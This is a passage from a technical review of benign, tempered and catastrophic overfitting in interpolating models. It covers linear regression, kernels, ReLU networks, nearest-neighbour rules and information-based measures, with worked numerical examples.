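Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov proved that the spiked smoother can learn at the best rate any method can guarantee for functions that change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs. If the inputs are spread fairly evenly and $a$ is less than half the number of dimensions $d$, then with the right bandwidth the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. With one-dimensional inputs, a thousand times as much data cuts the error a hundredfold. The limit on $a$ stops a single nearby label from dominating the average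 too often.

The method predates the debate about neural networks. According to *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025), Shepard used such weights in 1968 to reconstruct smooth surfaces, and Devroye and colleagues proved the first statistical guarantees in 1998.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, describe the smoother as a sum of two parts:

$$\hat f = \hat f_0 + \Delta$$

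The simple part $\hat f_0$ makes the useful predictions, and the spiky part $\Delta$ adds whatever is needed to match the label at each training point. Any good model can be made to fit the training labels exactly in this way and remain good, provided that the average of $\Delta^2$ over new inputs is close to zero. Training error is no guide to the quality of $\hat f_0$, because the smoother has zero training error at every bandwidth, even when it averages over far too many or far too few examples. *Fit without fear* points out that the smoother also predicts poorly at most of the training inputs, because it returns their noisy labels. This does no harm because new inputs almost never coincide exactly with training inputs.

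### Storing noise in directions that hardly matter

A linear model cannot change its prediction only near a single example, because each of its weights applies to every input. With enough dimensions, it can still fit noisy labels exactly with little effect on its predictions for new inputs.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and each input consists of 100,000 independent numbers with mean zero. Ten of these numbers have variance 1 and determine the label, apart from noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The other 99,990, which we call the small directions, have variance 0.0001 and are unrelated to the label.

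An input's components in the small directions have a squared length of about $99{,}990 \times 0.0001 \approx 10$. For two different inputs, these components are nearly at right angles, with an inner product of about $\pm 0.03$. Training can fit a noise value $\xi$ in one label by adding $\xi/10$ times that example's small-direction components to the weights. This raises the prediction for that example by $\xi$ and changes the prediction for any other input by only about $0.003\,\xi$. The weights can store all 1,000 noise values this way, much like the vector $w_2$ in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier.

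On a new input, the 1,000 small disturbances have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum is about $\sqrt{1{,}000} \times 0.003\,\sigma \approx 0.1\,\sigma$, which adds about 1% of the noise variance to the squared error. Estimating the ten important weights from 1,000 noisy labels adds about $10/1{,}000$ of the noise variance, another 1%, as it would in ordinary regression.

The minimum-norm fit, which gradient descent from zero reaches, does almost exactly this. Let $u$ be the ten important weights, and let $e_i$ be the part of label $i$ that they leave unexplained. The small directions must supply each $e_i$, which adds about $e_i^2/10$ to the squared length of the weights. The shortest perfect fit therefore minimises approximately

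$$\|u\|^2 + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^n e_i^2$$

Multiplying this by 10 gives the objective of ridge regression with a penalty of 10, although nobody added a penalty. The penalty multiplies the ten weights by about $1{,}000/1{,}010$, which shrinks them by about 1%. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call this self-induced regularisation. It comes from the distribution of the inputs, unlike implicit bias, which comes from the training algorithm.

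### The theorem for linear regression

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives general conditions under which the minimum-norm fit can fit noisy labels exactly with little harm to its predictions. The inputs may have any number of dimensions, even infinitely many. They can always be described along uncorrelated directions, ranked by variance, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$. The theorem assumes that an input's components along these directions are independent, that these components and the noise have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve, and that a perfect fit to the training data is possible.

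Two effective ranks measure how many directions remain after the first $k$. If $T_k = \lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\dots$ is the total variance of the remaining directions, the ranks are

$$r_k = \frac{T_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{T_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\dots}$$

If the $m$ remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal $m$. If a few of them have most of the variance, both ranks are much smaller than $m$. In the example with 100,000 directions, the ranks increase sharply once $k$ covers all ten important directions.

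| Directions set aside ($k$) | $r_k$ | $R_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 9 | 11 | 121 |
| 10 | 99,990 | 99,990 |

The split index $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant greater than 1. Directions up to $k^*$ are used for prediction, and those beyond it absorb the noise. Here $k^*$ is 10 for any $b$ up to 99. The split is used only in the analysis, not in training.

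If $k^*$ is at least a certain fraction of $n$, the expected excess risk is at least a constant multiple of $\sigma^2$, and overfitting is not benign. Otherwise, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess risk is at most

$$c\,\|w^*\|^2\lambda_1\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{r_0}{n}},\ \frac{r_0}{n},\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right\} + c\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

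where $w^*$ are the true weights, $\sigma^2$ stands for the noise level and $c$ is a constant. The first part is the signal term, which bounds how much the fit distorts the true relationship. The second is the noise term. Its bracket combines the cost of estimating the $k^*$ important weights with the noise that leaks out of the small directions. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the expected excess risk is at least $\sigma^2/c$ times the same bracket, so the noise term is not just a loose upper bound.

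For the example, the bracket is

$$\frac{10}{1{,}000}+\frac{1{,}000}{99{,}990}\approx 0.02$$

or about 2% of the noise variance, in agreement with the direct calculation. The theorem gives this only up to the constant $c$, whose value it leaves unspecified.

The signal term is much looser. It gives $\sqrt{20/1{,}000} \approx 0.14$ times the squared length of the true weights, whereas shrinking the ten weights by 1% adds only about 0.0001 times that squared length to the error. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin present a sharper version, due to Tsigler and Bartlett, that gives this smaller value. It also includes the error from any true weights in the small directions, which the minimum-norm fit mostly fails to learn.

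### Many small directions with a small total variance

With only 1,990 small directions in place of 99,990, the bracket becomes

$$\frac{10}{1{,}000}+\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}990}\approx 0.51$$

so the noise term rises to about half the noise variance, again up to a constant. The small directions of two inputs now overlap by about 2% of their squared length, compared with 0.3% before, and the noise stored for each example disturbs predictions for all the others. The true cost is probably higher still. The formula of Hastie and colleagues for directions of equal variance puts the leakage at $1/(1.99-1)$, or about 101% of the noise variance.

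$R_k$ can never exceed the number of small directions, so the leakage $n/R_k$ is low only if there are many more small directions than examples. A leakage of 1% requires at least 100 small directions per example. The variance of these directions must also be spread over many of them. If nearly all the variance of the 99,990 small directions lay in 2,000 of them, $R_k$ would be about 2,000 and the leakage about half.

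The total variance of the small directions must also be small compared with the number of examples. If each direction had variance 0.01 instead of 0.0001, the noise term would still be about 2%, but the self-induced penalty would rise from 10 to 1,000 and shrink the ten important weights by half.

*The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) shows that fitting the labels exactly can be harmful even when they contain no noise. In one of its examples, the signal has variance 100, there are 50,000 irrelevant directions of variance 1, and there are 500 training examples. The noise bracket is only about 1.2%, yet the interpolating fit halves the signal. Its squared error on new inputs is 0.2525, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. The best weighted sum of the training inputs reaches a similar error with about 15 examples, but it must predict about 26 on training examples whose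 labels are all 1, so it fits the training data far worse than a model that always outputs zero. The example is stylised, because the irrelevant parts of the training inputs are exactly at right angles to each other.

Halving the signal matters less in classification, where only the sign of the output counts. On new inputs, the interpolating fit in this example has the right sign about 97% of the time. Theorists therefore define benign overfitting separately for regression and classification, and it occurs under broader conditions in classification.

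### A narrow condition in infinitely many dimensions

Some methods, including regression with many common kernels, correspond to linear regression on an infinite list of features. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same while the data grow, benign overfitting requires the variances to fall at almost exactly one rate. Bartlett and colleagues considered variances of the form

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{k^{\alpha}\,\ln^{\beta}(k+1)}$$

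and proved that overfitting is benign only if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$.

If the variances fall like $1/k^2$, the effective rank $r_k$ is about $k$, so the split index $k^*$ must be at least about as large as the number of examples $n$, and $k^*/n$ does not shrink as $n$ grows. If they fall more slowly than $1/k$, their sum is infinite, which the setting does not allow. The permitted rates lie just inside the boundary at which the sum becomes infinite, and even there the error shrinks very slowly. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$, the noise term is of the order of $1/\ln n$, which is 14% for a thousand examples and 7% for a million.

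The condition is much easier to meet when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, $n$. Suppose the variances of the original directions fall exponentially, and every input also contains a little random noise of equal variance in each of $p$ directions. Overfitting is then benign if $p$ grows faster than $n$ and the total variance of the added noise grows more slowly than $n$ but is not exponentially small. An exponentially small total would put the split index too far down the list of original directions. Bartlett and colleagues therefore regard benign overfitting as typical when the number of dimensions is large but finite, and as an exception when it is infinite.

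### Few dimensions and smooth fits

Low-variance directions are scarce when inputs have few dimensions and the model is smooth. The Laplace kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|/s}$ up to scale, is an example. In one dimension, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin compare its minimum-norm interpolator to a rope hanging from nails at the heights of the labels. With a large $s$, the rope runs straight from nail to nail, so the noise in each label also affects predictions between the nails. With a small $s$, the rope drops to zero between the nails and loses the signal along with the noise. Rakhlin and Zhai proved that no choice of $s$, even one that depends on the data, makes the error vanish.

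The same kernel can do better in high dimensions. For kernels based on inner products and inputs with $d$ independent coordinates, the noise term is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d^{\,j}}{n}+\frac{n}{d^{\,j+1}}$$

when $n$ lies between $d^{\,j}$ and $d^{\,j+1}$. The model learns polynomials of degree up to $j$, and those of higher degree absorb the noise. With 100 dimensions, the expression is 0.2 for 1,000 examples, about 1 for 10,000 and 0.2 again for 100,000. At 10,000 examples, there are about as many polynomials of degree two as examples, so they no longer hide the noise and the data are not yet sufficient to learn them.

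Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mind the spikes* that smoothness is the obstacle to fitting noisy labels without harm, and that the number of dimensions only affects how sharp the spikes that fit the noise must be. For a broad class of kernels in fixed dimension, they proved that if a fit's training error is clearly below the noise level, even if it is not zero, its excess risk does not shrink to zero as the sample grows, unless its norm is much larger than that of the minimum-norm interpolator. A similar result covers infinitely wide ReLU networks in the lazy regime.

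Their remedy is to add a second, very narrow kernel of small height $\rho$ to the ordinary one. The narrow kernel equals $\rho$ at a training point and almost zero everywhere else, so interpolating with the sum amounts to ridge regression with the ordinary kernel plus a thin spike at each example. For networks, the equivalent is a small, rapid oscillation in the activation function. In one experiment, each hidden unit computed approximately

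$$\max(x,0) + 0.014\,\sin(100x+\pi/4)$$

instead of the plain ReLU. Haas and colleagues trained networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points on a circle. The ordinary network overfitted harmfully, while the modified one interpolated the points and came close to the lowest possible test error. When they removed the oscillation after training, the remaining ReLU network traced the smooth signal without the spikes. Fifteen points on a circle are a proof of concept, and the researchers do not know which activation functions would work for larger architectures.

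### Two-layer networks

The linear theorem does not apply directly to neural networks. Bartlett and colleagues point out that even in the lazy regime, a network's features are not made of the independent components the theorem requires.

Several groups have proved that benign overfitting can occur in networks with one hidden layer, under convenient assumptions about the data. Frei and colleagues studied classes that form well-separated clusters in high dimensions, and Cao and colleagues studied convolutional networks. Both used modified versions of the ReLU, and later papers extended their results to the ReLU itself.

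*From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) studies an even simpler task. Inputs lie at random on a sphere, and the correct label is always $+1$, but each training label is flipped to $-1$ with probability $p$. The network has to fit the flipped labels and still answer $+1$ on new inputs. The paper assumes that training ends at a point satisfying the KKT conditions for the widest margin, and that the network's squared norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. Under these assumptions, the error on correctly labelled new inputs is close to zero if the noise rate is below some constant and the input dimension is at least of the order of $n^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The result does not depend on the network's width.

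The proof compares two ways of fitting the data. In high dimensions, random inputs are nearly at right angles, so a network can treat each one separately. It can fit every label this way, which requires a squared norm that grows with the number of correct labels. Or it can use the bias terms, constants added inside each hidden unit, to output $+1$ by default, and add weights only for the flipped examples. With 1,000 examples and 5% flipped labels, the squared norms scale with 950 and 50 respectively. A network with a small enough norm must therefore output $+1$ by default, and the weights that fit the flipped examples hardly affect its output on new inputs.

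The bias terms are essential to this argument. A network with two hidden units and no biases that fits even one flipped label gets at least half of all new inputs wrong. The argument also relies on the assumption about the norm, which the KKT conditions alone do not guarantee. Kornowski and colleagues removed this assumption in a second theorem, but only for fixed output weights, a noise rate of at most the order of $1/W^2$ for a network with $W$ hidden units, and an input dimension of the order of $n^4W^4$. With 50 hidden units, that noise rate is of the order of 0.04%.

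These dimensions are far higher than those of ordinary image data. For the CIFAR-10 training set, $n^2$ is 2.5 billion, but each image has only 3,072 numbers. Kornowski and colleagues proved that with one-dimensional inputs, the error remains at a level set by the noise rate. In experiments with 500 and 2,000 examples, the behaviour changed gradually between these two extremes as the dimension grew. For 500 examples and low noise rates, the error was close to zero well before the dimension reached $n^2$. When nearly half of the labels were flipped, it stayed clearly above zero even at the highest dimensions tested. Networks with 50 and 3,000 hidden units gave almost the same results.

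### Other norms and other distributions

Nearly all of this theory concerns the minimum Euclidean norm, whereas Adam favours solutions whose largest single weight is small. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, extended the theory to such cases in September 2026. They consider the whole family of $\ell_p$ norms:

$$\|w\|_p = \Big(\sum_j |w_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

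The sum of absolute values is the case $p=1$, the Euclidean norm is $p=2$, and the limit $p=\infty$ is the largest absolute weight. Suppose there are $N$ small directions, each of variance $s^2$, and a fixed number of important ones that contain the whole signal. For every $p$ from 2 upwards, overfitting is benign if

$$s^2 N^{2/q} \ll n \ll N, \qquad \text{where } \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

and $\ll$ means that the ratio tends to zero as the data grow. For the Euclidean norm, $q=2$, and the example with 99,990 small directions satisfies the condition comfortably, since 10 is much less than 1,000 and 1,000 is much less than 99,990.

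For the largest-weight norm, $q=1$, and the left-hand side is about a million, far more than the 1,000 examples. The small directions would need a variance far below $10^{-7}$ to satisfy the condition. Suppose one important direction has a true weight of 1, the noise has variance 1 and all the inputs are Gaussian. The calculation behind the theorem shows that a model can fit both signal and noise without using the important direction, by giving all 99,990 small directions weights of at most about 0.06. The minimum-norm solution therefore has no weight above about 0.06 and misses most of the signal. Whether fitting the noise does harm can thus depend on the optimiser, even on the same data.

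Earlier results for norms other than the Euclidean one applied only to Gaussian inputs. Barzilai and Shamir allow any inputs with independent components and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, for every $p$ greater than 1. A sum of many independent numbers behaves roughly like a Gaussian variable whatever the numbers' distribution, so the small directions absorb noise in nearly the same way as with Gaussian inputs.

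The argument fails for $p=1$. With Gaussian inputs and suitable variances, the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights overfits benignly, and its excess risk is of order $\sigma^2/\ln(d/n)$. Barzilai and Shamir replaced the Gaussian values with random signs, so that every component of an input equals plus or minus a fixed number. They proved that for some well-behaved noise distribution, the excess risk is at least $\sigma^2\ln(n)/9$ with probability at least one fifth, a bound that grows with more data instead of vanishing.

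The two cases differ because the important weights minimise different measures of error. With Gaussian inputs, the size of the weights needed to fit the leftover errors depends on the sum of their squares, so the important weights come out close to a least-squares fit. With random signs and enough dimensions, every possible pattern of signs occurs among the small directions, so the size of the weights needed depends only on the largest leftover error. Suppose 100 examples share an input of 1 in the important direction, 99 have the label 0 and one has the label 3 because of noise. Least squares gives a weight of 0.03, while minimising the largest error gives 1.5. The most extreme noise value grows with the number of examples.

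This counterexample needs more than $2n\cdot 2^n$ dimensions, which is over 64 billion for 30 examples. But the weakness also appears at ordinary sizes. When Barzilai and Shamir fitted 75 noisy points with 2,000 cosine features, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights predicted much worse than the solutions with the smallest Euclidean norm or the smallest maximum absolute weight.

The exact shape of the distribution seems to matter less for the Euclidean norm. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) gives a sufficient condition, again in terms of an effective rank, for inputs with heavier tails than the original theorem allows. The inputs must mainly avoid clustering too closely around zero in any direction, though the noise must still have light tails.

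## Do real networks fit noise without harm?

A model can provably fit noisy labels exactly and still approach the Bayes risk, but most of the proofs assume either far more dimensions than examples or fits with very sharp spikes. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) tested ordinary networks on ordinary data. They found that noisy labels raise a network's error by a moderate amount that more data does not remove, which they called tempered overfitting.

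### Three possible limits

A learning procedure is a rule that turns a training set of any size into a model. It may treat different sizes differently, for instance by using a wider network for more data. Let $\mathcal{R}_n$ be the risk of the model that a procedure produces from $n$ examples, averaged over training sets and any randomness in training. Mallinar and colleagues classify procedures by the limit of $\mathcal{R}_n$ as $n$ grows. In the table, $R^*$ is the Bayes risk and $K$ is the number of classes, which are all equally common.

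| Type | Limit in regression (squared error) | Limit in classification |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | $R^*$ | $R^*$ |
| Tempered | Above $R^*$ but finite | Above $R^*$ but below $1-1/K$ |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | $1-1/K$, the error of random guessing |

These definitions do not mention training error, so they also cover methods that don't interpolate. A class of models too small to contain the true relationship has a tempered limit even when the labels are clean. To find out how much harm the noise does, Mallinar and colleagues vary it and plot a noise profile, the limiting risk at each noise level $\sigma$:

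$$P(\sigma) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[R\big(A_n(D_n(\sigma))\big)\right]$$

Here $D_n(\sigma)$ is a training set of $n$ examples with noise of level $\sigma$ added to its labels, and $A_n$ is the procedure used for $n$ examples. In classification, $\sigma$ is the probability that a label is flipped. In practice, researchers estimate the limit of infinite $n$ from a series of increasingly large training sets.

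### The nearest neighbour as a worked case

The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest training example, so it fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Suppose there are two classes, and every label in the training and test data is flipped with probability $p = 10\%$. With enough data, the closest example is so similar to the new input that both have the same correct label. The rule then disagrees with the correct label whenever the neighbour's label is flipped, which happens 10% of the time. It disagrees with the noisy test label when exactly one of the two labels is flipped:

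$$2p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$$

The best possible error on noisy test labels is 10%. More data cannot close the 8-percentage-point gap, because a closer neighbour is just as likely to have a wrong label.

Taking a majority vote among several neighbours reduces the harm, but the rule then no longer fits every training label.

| Neighbours that vote | Limiting error on correct labels | Limiting error on noisy labels |
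|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 10.7% |
| Slowly growing with the data | 0% | 10% |

The rule is tempered with any fixed number of neighbours, but benign if the number grows in proportion to the logarithm of $n$.

### Networks trained on flipped labels

Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They left out frogs and horses to keep the two classes equal, leaving 40,000 training images. They flipped up to half of the training labels, trained without weight decay or dropout until the network fit them all, and measured the error on test images with correct labels. The error rose with the share of flipped labels and, as the training set grew, levelled off above zero.

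They found the same pattern on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, and in a single run of a different convolutional network on CINIC-10, a larger image collection. They also found it on a much simpler task, where the inputs were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions and the correct label was always $+1$. After fitting a training set with some flipped labels, the network still misclassified some new points, even with 360,000 training examples.

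For classification, the noise profiles approached straight lines with a slope of about one, so flipping an extra 10% of the training labels added about 10 percentage points to the error measured against correct labels. The nearest-neighbour rule has the same profile. Mallinar and colleagues regard this shape as unexplained, because it is not obvious why a network would reproduce the noise at the same rate.

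Mallinar and colleagues followed a network over time and saw it learn the pattern before the noise, much as Arpit and colleagues had found. The targets were 1 plus noise of variance 1. The test error fell close to 1, the lowest possible value, then rose as the network fitted the noise, and levelled off.

Stopping earlier avoided most of the harm. On photographs of house-number digits 0 and 1, the error of Wide ResNets stopped at the best point approached zero as the data grew, even with many flipped labels. Networks trained to interpolation on the same data soon settled on the sloping profile. Mallinar and colleagues concluded that early-stopped networks are benign and interpolating ones are tempered.

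That contrast may not hold for the best image classifiers. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) proposes, from experiments with several convolutional and residual networks, that large, deep networks with competitive test performance gain nothing from early stopping, even with extensive label noise. Mallinar and colleagues deliberately left out most regularisation and acknowledged that their networks fell short of the state of the art, so the two sets of experiments cover different kinds of training. The two findings are also compatible in principle, because a network's error can be lowest at the end of training and still settle above the Bayes risk as the training set grows.

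There is therefore good evidence of tempered overfitting in networks with plain training on moderately sized image datasets. The evidence that networks generally overfit this way is weaker, because 40,000 images is a small sample for estimating behaviour in the limit of infinite data, and Mallinar and colleagues left open whether networks might overfit benignly on other tasks.

### Kernels of all three types

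For kernel regression, Mallinar and colleagues could calculate the limit. A kernel method builds its predictions from a fixed list of functions, the kernel's eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue, which determines how readily the method uses it. Let $L_i$, between 0 and 1, be the share of the $i$-th function that the method learns from $n$ examples. If there is no ridge penalty, these shares add up to $n$. For large $n$, the expected test error is approximately

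$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With 1,000 examples, the method might learn 1,000 functions completely and nothing of the others. The sum of squares is then 1,000, the denominator is zero and the error is unbounded, as at the peak of double descent. If it learns half of each of 2,000 functions, the sum is 500 and the error is $2\sigma^2$. If it learns 1% of each of 100,000 functions, the sum is 10 and the error is $1.01\sigma^2$. Spreading the fit over many functions makes the noise harmless, which is also what a large effective rank achieves in linear regression.

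How fast the eigenvalues fall determines how far the fit spreads.

| Method | Eigenvalues | Limit of test error | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kernel with a fixed ridge penalty | Any | $\sigma^2$ | Benign |
| No penalty, extremely slow decline | $1/(i\ln^{\alpha} i)$ with $\alpha>1$ | $\sigma^2$ | Benign |
| No penalty, power law | $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$ | $\alpha\sigma^2$ | Tempered |
| No penalty, Gaussian kernel | Faster than any power of $i$ | Infinite | Catastrophic |

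The Laplace kernel follows a power law with $\alpha = 1 + 1/d$ for inputs of $d$ dimensions, as do infinitely wide ReLU networks in the lazy regime for inputs on a sphere. The formula therefore predicts an excess error of $\sigma^2/d$, which is 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions.

The calculation uses approximations from statistical physics that treat the eigenfunctions as random Gaussian numbers. In one dimension, the resulting formula gives the right type of overfitting but not the exact constant. The Laplace fit there approaches straight lines between neighbouring labels. At a fraction $t$ of the way from one training point to the next, the noise in the prediction has variance $((1-t)^2+t^2)\sigma^2$, which averages $\tfrac{2}{3}\sigma^2$ over the interval, whereas the formula predicts $\sigma^2$. Mallinar and colleagues' experiments did not settle whether the excess is exactly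 $\sigma^2/d$ or a smaller multiple of it.

The type of overfitting also describes what happens as the number of training examples grows without limit, which a real dataset may never approach. The Gaussian kernel's overfitting did not look catastrophic on MNIST. With data on a sphere in about 1,000 dimensions, it had not become catastrophic even with a million examples.

### Fixed or growing dimension

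The kernel formula explains why tempered overfitting doesn't contradict the benign theorems. An excess error of $\sigma^2/d$ stays the same if $n$ grows while $d$ is fixed, and vanishes if $d$ grows too. Most benign theorems let $d$ grow with $n$, often with at least as many dimensions as examples. Mallinar and colleagues argue that keeping $d$ fixed is more realistic, because a CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers however many photographs there are.

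Kornowski and colleagues show that two-layer ReLU networks overfit benignly on a task whose correct label is always $+1$, if the input dimension is at least roughly the square of the number of examples. With one-dimensional inputs, overfitting on the same task is tempered. In that case, if training ends at a local minimum of the margin problem, the error measured against the correct labels is proportional to the share $p$ of flipped labels.

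When a flipped point lies between two correctly labelled neighbours, the network's output runs in a straight line from $-1$ at the flipped point to $+1$ at the next one. It crosses zero halfway, so half of that gap gets the wrong label, just as with the nearest-neighbour rule. More data shortens the gaps but adds flipped points in proportion.

The theorem guarantees less if we assume only that training ends at a point satisfying the KKT conditions. The error then lies between constant multiples of $p^5$ and $\sqrt{p}$. For $p = 10\%$, $p^5$ is 0.00001 and $\sqrt{p}$ is about 0.32. The upper limit follows from the classical uniform convergence bound, because networks that satisfy these conditions and fit $n$ labels have a VC dimension of at most the order of $pn$.

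*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) extended the geometric argument to any fixed number of dimensions $d$. A Sobolev norm measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to some order $k$, averaged with a power $p \ge 1$ (here $p$ is not a noise rate). The theorem covers functions that fit noisy data exactly with a norm at most $\gamma$ times the smallest possible. If $k$ lies between $d/p$ and $1.5\,d/p$, their excess risk stays above a positive constant with high probability, however large the dataset is.

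In $d$ dimensions, $n$ training points lie about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. A function with a small norm cannot change quickly, so when it fits a noisy label, it typically stays wrong over a fixed fraction of that distance around the point. Each such region has a volume of order $1/n$, and the number of noisy labels is proportional to $n$, so the total volume of these regions stays roughly constant as $n$ grows.

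The lower limit on the harm shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^{-pd/(kp-d)}$. With three dimensions, $p=2$ and $k=2$, it falls 64-fold when the permitted norm doubles. Steeper functions can therefore avoid the harm, which agrees with Haas and colleagues' finding that fixed dimension is an obstacle only for fits with moderate derivatives. The theorem's assumptions also do not closely match ordinary networks. It covers regression losses, and for 3,072 dimensions and $p=2$ it requires between 1,537 and 2,303 derivatives, whereas the output of a ReLU network has kinks.

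Ordinary ReLU units can produce such local fits from suitable starting weights. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) proves that the training error and excess risk of a finite two-layer network can both approach zero as the data grow and the dimension stays fixed. The hidden weights and biases start from values, chosen independently of the data, that confine the network's adjustments to small regions. The paper calls the result "almost benign" because the training error only approaches zero. Harmless fitting is therefore possible in fixed dimension, but this proof relies on specially designed starting weights, and overfitting in networks with ordinary starting weights has so far mostly turned out to be tempered.

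### The smallest network and a random one

Results for one dimension and for very many dimensions leave out most real tasks. In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) covered part of the range in between for deep networks whose weights are all 0 or 1. They assumed that a fixed "teacher" network produces the correct labels and that each label is then flipped with probability $\varepsilon$. They studied two networks that fit the noisy data, the one with the fewest weights and one drawn at random from all that fit.

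Either way, if the flips are independent of the inputs, the error on noisy labels tends to $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. With 10% of labels flipped, this is 18%, the same as for nearest neighbour.

Part of the proof is a count of bits. To fit $N$ noisy labels, a network can combine a copy of the teacher with a record of which labels are flipped. Such a record takes about $H(\varepsilon)$ bits per example, where $H$ is the binary entropy,

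$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

For $\varepsilon = 10\%$ this is 0.47 bits, or about 23,000 bits for 50,000 examples, and Harel and colleagues constructed a network that stores the record in about that many weights. On the other side, a network with risk $R$ gets a fresh label right with probability $1-R$, and being right on all $N$ training labels takes at least about $\log_2\frac{1}{1-R}$ bits per example. The smallest network has no more than $H(\varepsilon)$ bits per example available, apart from the teacher, so its risk is at most

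$$1-2^{-H(\varepsilon)}$$

or 28% for $\varepsilon = 10\%$. This holds even if the flips depend on the inputs, and independence sharpens it to 18%.

The result for random networks limits the explanation that good fits occupy most of the weight space. A randomly drawn network that fits clean labels usually predicts well, but one that fits noisy labels shows tempered overfitting. This is consistent with the weaker guarantee that Madhow and Wang proved for wrong labels.

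The theorem requires networks with at least 16 layers and a width of more than the order of $N^{3/4}$. The number of examples must also exceed the order of $d^2\log d$ for inputs of $d$ bits. For 3,072 bits that is about 100 million examples, so the theorem doesn't apply to CIFAR-10.

### Noise that a model stores and noise that it uses

Interpolating models can thus have the same training error and very different risks. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (November 2026) separates storage from expression. Storage is the information the trained model contains about its training labels beyond what the inputs reveal. Expression is the part of that information that affects predictions on new inputs.

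Storage cannot explain the differences, because it is the same for every interpolator. Anyone who has the model and the training inputs can read off all the training labels, so the model must contain all the randomness in them. For $n$ examples this is exactly

$$n\,H(Y\mid X)$$

bits, where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about a label once the input is known. Bounds based on the information in the weights therefore cannot tell a benign interpolator from a tempered one.

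The expressed information $V$ is the entropy of the predictions a model would make for one new input if it were retrained many times on fresh samples. It is zero if all the predictions agree, 0.47 bits if they split nine to one between two classes, and 1 bit if they split evenly.

Nikolaou compared five learners on an artificial task. Each input consists of a number from 0 to 7 and 16 irrelevant bits. The correct label is 1 if the number is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. Training labels are flipped with probability 20% for even numbers and 10% for odd ones, so the Bayes risk is 15%. With 4,096 examples, an interpolator stores about 2,437 bits of noise. All five learners had a training error of 0.001, or about four examples, as expected when a few inputs occur twice with conflicting labels.

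| Learner | Expressed information (bits) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

The best learner is an artificial one that adds a lookup table to a good model, here a majority vote among the training examples with the same number. Its design therefore specifies in advance which part of the input matters. The random forest lacks this advantage, but it averages many trees that each memorise some wrong labels, and the averaging mostly cancels the effect of those labels.

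Expressed information also gives the size of the harm. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the label is 1, and $\pi(x)$ the probability that a retrained model departs from its most common prediction at $x$. If that most common prediction is right everywhere, then with two classes

$$\text{excess risk} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|2\eta(x)-1|\;\pi(x)\,\big]$$

and $\pi(x)$ follows directly from $V(x)$. With unlimited data, the nearest-neighbour rule departs from the right answer 20% of the time for even numbers, which costs $0.6\times0.2 = 0.12$, and 10% of the time for odd ones, which costs $0.8\times0.1=0.08$. The average is 0.10. The measured 0.125 is higher, probably because the closest of only 4,096 examples sometimes has a different number.

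A neural network with 512 hidden units showed no benign overfitting on this task. As its training set grew from 256 to 4,096 examples, its excess risk rose from 0.051 to 0.075 and its expressed information from 0.35 to 0.47 bits. On five small real datasets with up to 30% of labels flipped, ranking 19 learners by expressed information gave nearly the same order as ranking them by test error (median rank correlation 0.94). Nobody has yet made this comparison for large image networks.

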